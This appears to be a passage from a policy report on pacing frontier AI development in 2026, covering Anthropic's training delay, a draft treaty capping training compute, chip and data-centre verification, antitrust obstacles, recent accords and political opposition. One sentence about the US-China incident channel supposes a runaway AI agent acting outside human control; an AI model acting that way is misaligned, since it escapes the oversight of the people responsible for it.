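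Anthropic has also postponed the pretraining of its next model from November until at least January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He may extend the delay if he is dissatisfied with progress in January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic's shares rose on the day of the announcement, which suggests that investors did not mind the delay (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

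### A treaty to halt superintelligence

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for decades, have written one of the most detailed drafts of a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would accept these rules:

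- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and inspectors monitor training runs above 10²².
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ operations to train an existing model further.
- Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips has to be in a facility that inspectors monitor.
- Nobody may do research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

People could keep using existing models that are safe. The treaty would limit training to 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, which would stop the leading companies from training new models at their usual scale. According to the 2025 draft, the treaty could prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it at the time, but new methods might undermine it and the political will did not exist.

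| Proposal | Step at which it acts | Whom it would bind |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | None directly, though they observe every step inside the company | Frontier companies |
| Testing with a power to block | Training, internal use and commercial release | Frontier companies under US law |
| Speed limit | Internal use for capabilities research | Frontier companies under US law |
| Pacing thresholds | Training and deployment | Frontier companies under US law |
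| Draft treaty | Training, and the research that precedes it | Everyone in the member countries |

### What inspectors can count

Verification can provide some of the trust that a stag hunt requires. Chips are the easiest thing to verify. Carlsmith points out that frontier AI needs large amounts of computing power from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments leverage. A handful of factories make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could register each chip as it leaves the factory and later check that it is where its owner claims. Chips that companies have already bought or smugglers have moved would be harder to verify.

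Large data centres are hard to hide because satellites can photograph the buildings and electricity companies can measure the demand. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of the servers and cooling. A hundred thousand of them need about 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. A thousand chips would be easier to hide, since they need only about 1.4 megawatts, which an ordinary factory might use.

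Inspectors also have to know what the registered chips are doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposes that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are training. The developer would hand over a record of the training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether they get the same snapshots.

Inspectors could check a random sample of registered chips instead of every one. If a country secretly uses 1% of its registered chips for a forbidden run, inspectors who examine 300 at random have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was used (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). But sampling would not detect a run on unregistered chips.

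Research is much harder to observe. A researcher can test a better training method on a few chips and carry it to another country in their head. To enforce a ban on such research, governments would have to rely on interviews, informers and spies, intrusive methods that make enforcement itself dangerous.

The record with biological weapons is discouraging. The Soviet Union joined the convention that bans them and then ran an enormous secret programme. Negotiations to add inspections collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft after a decade of work (Ryan 2026, *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*). Ryan concludes that governments should start designing verification for AI early. That is sensible, but the example also shows that countries may accept a ban and still refuse inspections.

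### How much cheating each rule can tolerate

The treaty's limit on unmonitored clusters is low enough to leave little room for cheating. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 16 hidden H100s would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. A thousand would need a month, so inspectors would have to find a cluster of that size quickly to enforce the limit.

However, a cheater could break the limit without building superintelligence. The same thousand chips would need eight years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Cheaters can therefore exceed a strict limit by more than a loose one before anything terrible happens.

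Better algorithms shrink this margin. If the computing power needed for a given result falls to a third each year, then after a little over four years a cheater could do with 10²⁴ operations what takes 10²⁶ today. The margin may already be smaller than it looks, since Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train some models that advanced the frontier. The ban on research is therefore essential to the treaty, although it is the hardest part for inspectors to verify.

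Amodei's speed limit needs less verification because a single violation matters less. A company that ignores a 90-day wait gains at most 90 days on its competitors for that model. Evaluators inside the company could check records of which models its researchers used, but they would still have to judge what the researchers used those models for. An engineer who asks a new model to fix training software for a safety project, for example, may also be improving the next model. A perplexity limit would require less of this judgment.

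Countries that agree to a halt need some way to respond when verification fails. Carlsmith mentions that they could agree to build their data centres where the others could attack them if cooperation broke down. This might deter open violations, but it would not help against a project nobody had found, and a false alarm could start a war.

### Why competitors cannot simply agree

American companies could slow down sooner by private agreement, but competition law is an obstacle. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. OpenAI and Anthropic can each decide alone to delay a model without violating the Act, but if they agree that neither will train a new model before June, they are limiting what their customers can buy, much as two carmakers would if they agreed to stop releasing new cars.

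Companies that agree to delay powerful AI for safety reasons may still violate antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court did not accept the dangers of competition as a defense.

Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the large AI companies' request for an exemption from competition law a ruse. The suspicion is reasonable, because if the leading companies could jointly decide when anyone may train a stronger model, they could also protect themselves from new competitors and keep their prices high.

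Congress could avoid the antitrust problem by setting the limit itself, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Companies may also lobby together for such a law. A narrow exemption would be faster. It could cover only a published limit on training, expire after a year, and exclude any discussion of prices or customers. Companies already have more freedom to share testing methods and warn one another about incidents, because neither restricts what they sell.

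### What has been signed

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) lists Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI among the companies and describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits and scrutiny by company boards. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) notes that the signatories left open the possibility of legislation. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026) explains that the Accord creates no legally binding rules for now.

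None of its layers sets a shared limit on training or release. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The audits could still be useful if they get companies used to outside inspection, which any later limit would need.

After a summit in September, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could keep one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other, but it does not limit what either may build.

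Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of agreement on some "joint guardrails" without giving details, while according to the Chinese account the countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such commitment in the written statements released after the talks. Even if both governments honour such an agreement, it would govern how armies use AI and would not delay the training of a stronger model.

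The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of November 9, has more signatories, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed. They promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. The text contains no deadlines or common risk limits, and a company could keep every promise in it without delaying anything.

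In November 2026, some nonprofits sued to stop the development of more capable systems. The filing itself binds nobody, but a court order would bind the companies named in it, which none of the declarations can do. Their foreign competitors could carry on, and the judge would have to decide what counts as "more capable" and when the order should end.

### Who should set the pace

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting Amodei design the rules. He believes Amodei is sincere, but argues that Anthropic is winning the race and that everything in the September plan benefits it. He also rejects the comparison of embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The government requires those supervisors, and banks that misbehave face large fines. Evaluators invited in by a company may hope for a job there, since it can pay several times what they earn. Karpf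 compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose the fraud at its client Enron.

Amodei's November principles would address part of this by requiring evaluators and letting the government block a model. Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Congress could deal with the salaries by charging every frontier company a fee to pay the evaluators, and by making evaluators wait before taking a job at a company they have inspected.

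Karpf's point about who writes the rules still stands. Anthropic has already adopted early versions of several of its proposals, so a law based on them would cost it less than it would cost its competitors. This does not make the proposals wrong, but Congress should rely on people who do not sell AI for advice on thresholds.

Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts a good practice and competitors copy it to attract staff and customers. He says this works best if Anthropic leads, though he admits that a leading company also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic's "top" is still "woefully inadequate", so its competitors are copying poor standards while racing faster towards superintelligence.

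Amodei's evidence is that when a few recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic because of a practice, those companies adopt it. Mowshowitz accepts that this can happen, but worries that applicants may praise a practice mainly to show Anthropic that they fit in. Even if the effect is real, it spreads practices that help with recruitment, and a long delay in training may not be one of them.

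Häggström goes further and wants companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness of the danger. He thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Anyone who accepts his view of the danger would find the 14-day wait far too short. However, a company that stops alone cannot make its competitors stop.

### States outside the coalition

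Ryan criticizes Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposed a coalition of democracies that would coordinate regulation and share chips among trusted partners. An engineered virus would spread beyond the coalition's borders. Countries with weak health systems and poorly defended infrastructure are among the most exposed, yet in Ryan's reading, the essay includes them only as possible recipients of the benefits. He argues that the coalition could not easily see what happens outside it, and that people are less likely to obey rules they had no part in writing.

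He wants the United Nations General Assembly to begin work on verification, and he wants exposed states to help set testing standards. A body with broader legitimacy than any one coalition would then certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary.

The September plan partly answers the objection by adding coordination with authoritarian governments, but this mainly brings in rivals that can build powerful AI. Countries that cannot build it but could be harmed by it still have no clear role. One can reply that a halt needs the consent of those who own the chips, and that a negotiation among nearly 200 governments might take too long to avert the danger. The United States and China could therefore agree first. They would soon need others, though, because a company could escape the limits by building its data centre in a country that hadn't joined.

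### The administration's opposition

The US government is a more immediate obstacle. Bloomberg reported that on November 19 Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". In response to the usual worry about China, Amodei and Mowshowitz say stricter export controls could preserve enough of the American lead to leave time for safety work at home. But these controls may also make an agreement with Beijing harder to reach.

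Yet the same administration intervened in the releases of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June. Amodei's proposal would also let officials stop training, but would require them to follow a defined procedure.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that the administration would veto anything they passed. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, so Democrats would need many Republican votes. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan thinks some Republicans may cooperate because they have seen the consequences of inaction.

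The states can act without the president. Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum standards, leaving states free to set stricter rules, and Mowshowitz agrees about frontier models. A weak federal law that overrode state rules would be worse than none, because it would restrict the only American legislatures whose bills Trump cannot veto.
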